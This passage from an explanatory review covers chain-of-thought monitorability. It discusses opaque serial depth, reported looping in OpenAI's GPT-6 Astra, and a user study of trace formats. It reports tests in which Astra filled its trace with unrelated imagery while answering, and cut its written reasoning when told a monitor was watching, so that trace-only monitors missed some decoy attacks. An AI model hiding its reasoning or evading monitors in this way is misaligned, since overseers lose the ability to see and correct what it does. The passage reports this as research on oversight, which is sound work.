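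All of this depends on first deciding what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces draft text at each step instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't. The same doubt applies to ordinary traces. The maze models that wrote another maze's search trace passed all their work through written tokens, but a person reading those tokens would have learned nothing about how the models solved their own mazes.

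In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) replace that judgement with a rule about a model's history. A point in the computation counts as readable if training on human text first shaped its output, nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs, and nobody has modified the model to treat the output as another kind of data. This rule is easier to apply, though a private shorthand made of ordinary words would seem to pass. Across open-weight models, they found that opaque serial depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. They want developers to report it for their own models, alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor those models.

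### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report's source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a co-author of Sheffield and colleagues' paper, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), several researchers said that Astra's own reasoning might be no harder to monitor, but they feared that looping would become normal and that competitors would take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

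Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring traces and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper that described traces as a useful but possibly fragile safety tool and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The paper also called for developers to report on monitorability, and under the EU's code of practice such reports are filed with the AI Office, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

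Pachocki confirmed the limit on depth but did not say whether Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to Pachocki's post. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much looping the model used, which would amount to admitting that it loops. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

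A factor of two in depth is reassuring if the worry is that a model will hardly need to write. GPT-4 could do little without written steps, and a model twice as deep should still need them for long problems. But doubling the depth can more than double what a model can do without writing. In the experiments on rearranging five objects, small transformers with eight layers could track more than three times as many steps without writing as those with four. The ratio also doesn't measure how well a model uses its depth.

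### How readable Astra's reasoning is

OpenAI confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". "Full-context" means that the monitor sees both the trace and the model's actions. When the monitor saw only the trace, the gap mostly closed for longer traces, although in a few test settings Astra's longer traces were still less faithful or legible than Sol's. When the monitor saw only the actions, Astra was easier to monitor than Sol.

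AISI tested how hard a competition mathematics problem each model could solve without writing a trace. It reported the result as a time horizon, the length of problem a model solves half the time. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. AISI could usually understand Astra's raw traces, but they were more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases with no clear meaning. It also saw early signs that Astra's traces became less legible in the later turns of a long task.

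In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models had little control over the form of their traces. Astra has much more control. When OpenAI told models how to write their traces, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

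Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, then answered correctly. The trace doesn't show where the answer came from. But a model can answer a recall question like this in a single pass, so the result would be more worrying on a problem that needs written work.

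OpenAI also tested that case by giving Astra a programming task together with a mathematics problem that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and telling it to hide the answer in its code. Astra solved some of these problems, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics in its traces and actions noticed every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. This is the best evidence from a frontier model for METR's argument that a trace is most informative when the model needs it, though the monitor might have done worse if it hadn't known what to look for.

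Tasks that need little written work are easier to hide. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, but didn't ask it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote far less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. For some of the missed attacks, Astra had written no trace. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

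None of these results shows that looping is responsible. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts that it is. According to the Chinese edition in 华尔街见闻, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This explains shorter traces well, but not why Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most output lengths, or why it could solve much harder problems with no trace. Those changes need another cause, which could still be better training instead of looping.

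### Pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of such causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, with Pachocki among its authors. It measured what models can do without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one when told to. A model that does well at either could be harder to monitor, because it can leave its reasoning out of the trace or reshape what it writes there. Both measures are imperfect proxies, according to the study, because being able to evade monitoring is different from tending to do so.

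| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Better prediction of text in pretraining | More ability without a trace |
| Some changes of architecture | More ability without a trace |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the trace |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the trace |

OpenAI measured prediction by the perplexity of the base model, meaning the model before any training to reason. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

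$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Human writing often states a result without the working, so to predict such text well, a model probably has to do some of the working in a single pass. This would explain why models with lower perplexity tend to be better at answering directly.

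This is awkward for developers, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Draganover, who collected evidence of the same relationship, wants every leading company to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' ability without a reasoning trace changes with perplexity. The relationship is a correlation, and base models with lower perplexity often have more layers too. But Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown only slowly, at least in open-weight models, so it may explain only a small part of the relationship.

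The study supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring would become harder without any change of architecture. It also partly supports his critics, because it lists architecture among the causes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as the models become more intelligent, and AISI has seen the same trend in its own pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

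### Formats people prefer and formats that help them

Even a complete trace is of little use to a reader who can't find the mistake in it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, using 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 answered questions on arithmetic, general facts and logic in all six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in every format. For nine of these, they made copies of some traces and put one deliberate error in each copy.

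Each participant worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. On one problem they picked out the important steps, on another they looked for errors, and on the third they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning. At the end they chose a favourite format.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Correct traces wrongly flagged | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
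| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts, with one of those attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats, although plain steps help them more. Plain steps were best for locating errors and avoiding false alarms, and participants rated them the easiest to understand. The preference for structure is much less clear, because the plan format got 13 votes and plain steps tied for second with 11.

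The false alarm rates are also based on few judgments, because each participant judged each format once in this part of the study and some of those traces contained an error. The 20.8% for smaller problems is probably 5 false alarms out of 24, and the 7.7% for plain steps is probably 2 out of 26. Chance could easily produce that gap. The difference in locating errors is more convincing. Participants seem to have missed one error in 22 with plain steps, but more than two in five with a plan. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, smaller problems and templates.

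Participants' beliefs about a format were a poor predictor of how they performed with it. More participants chose the "smaller problems" format than any other as the best for evaluating an answer critically, but it had the highest rate of false alarms.

Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two readers pick different steps, at most one can be right, so people may be little better than the language models that judged the importance of steps poorly. The traces in this study averaged fewer than four steps, while a developer looking for an error in a raw trace may have to read tens of thousands of tokens.
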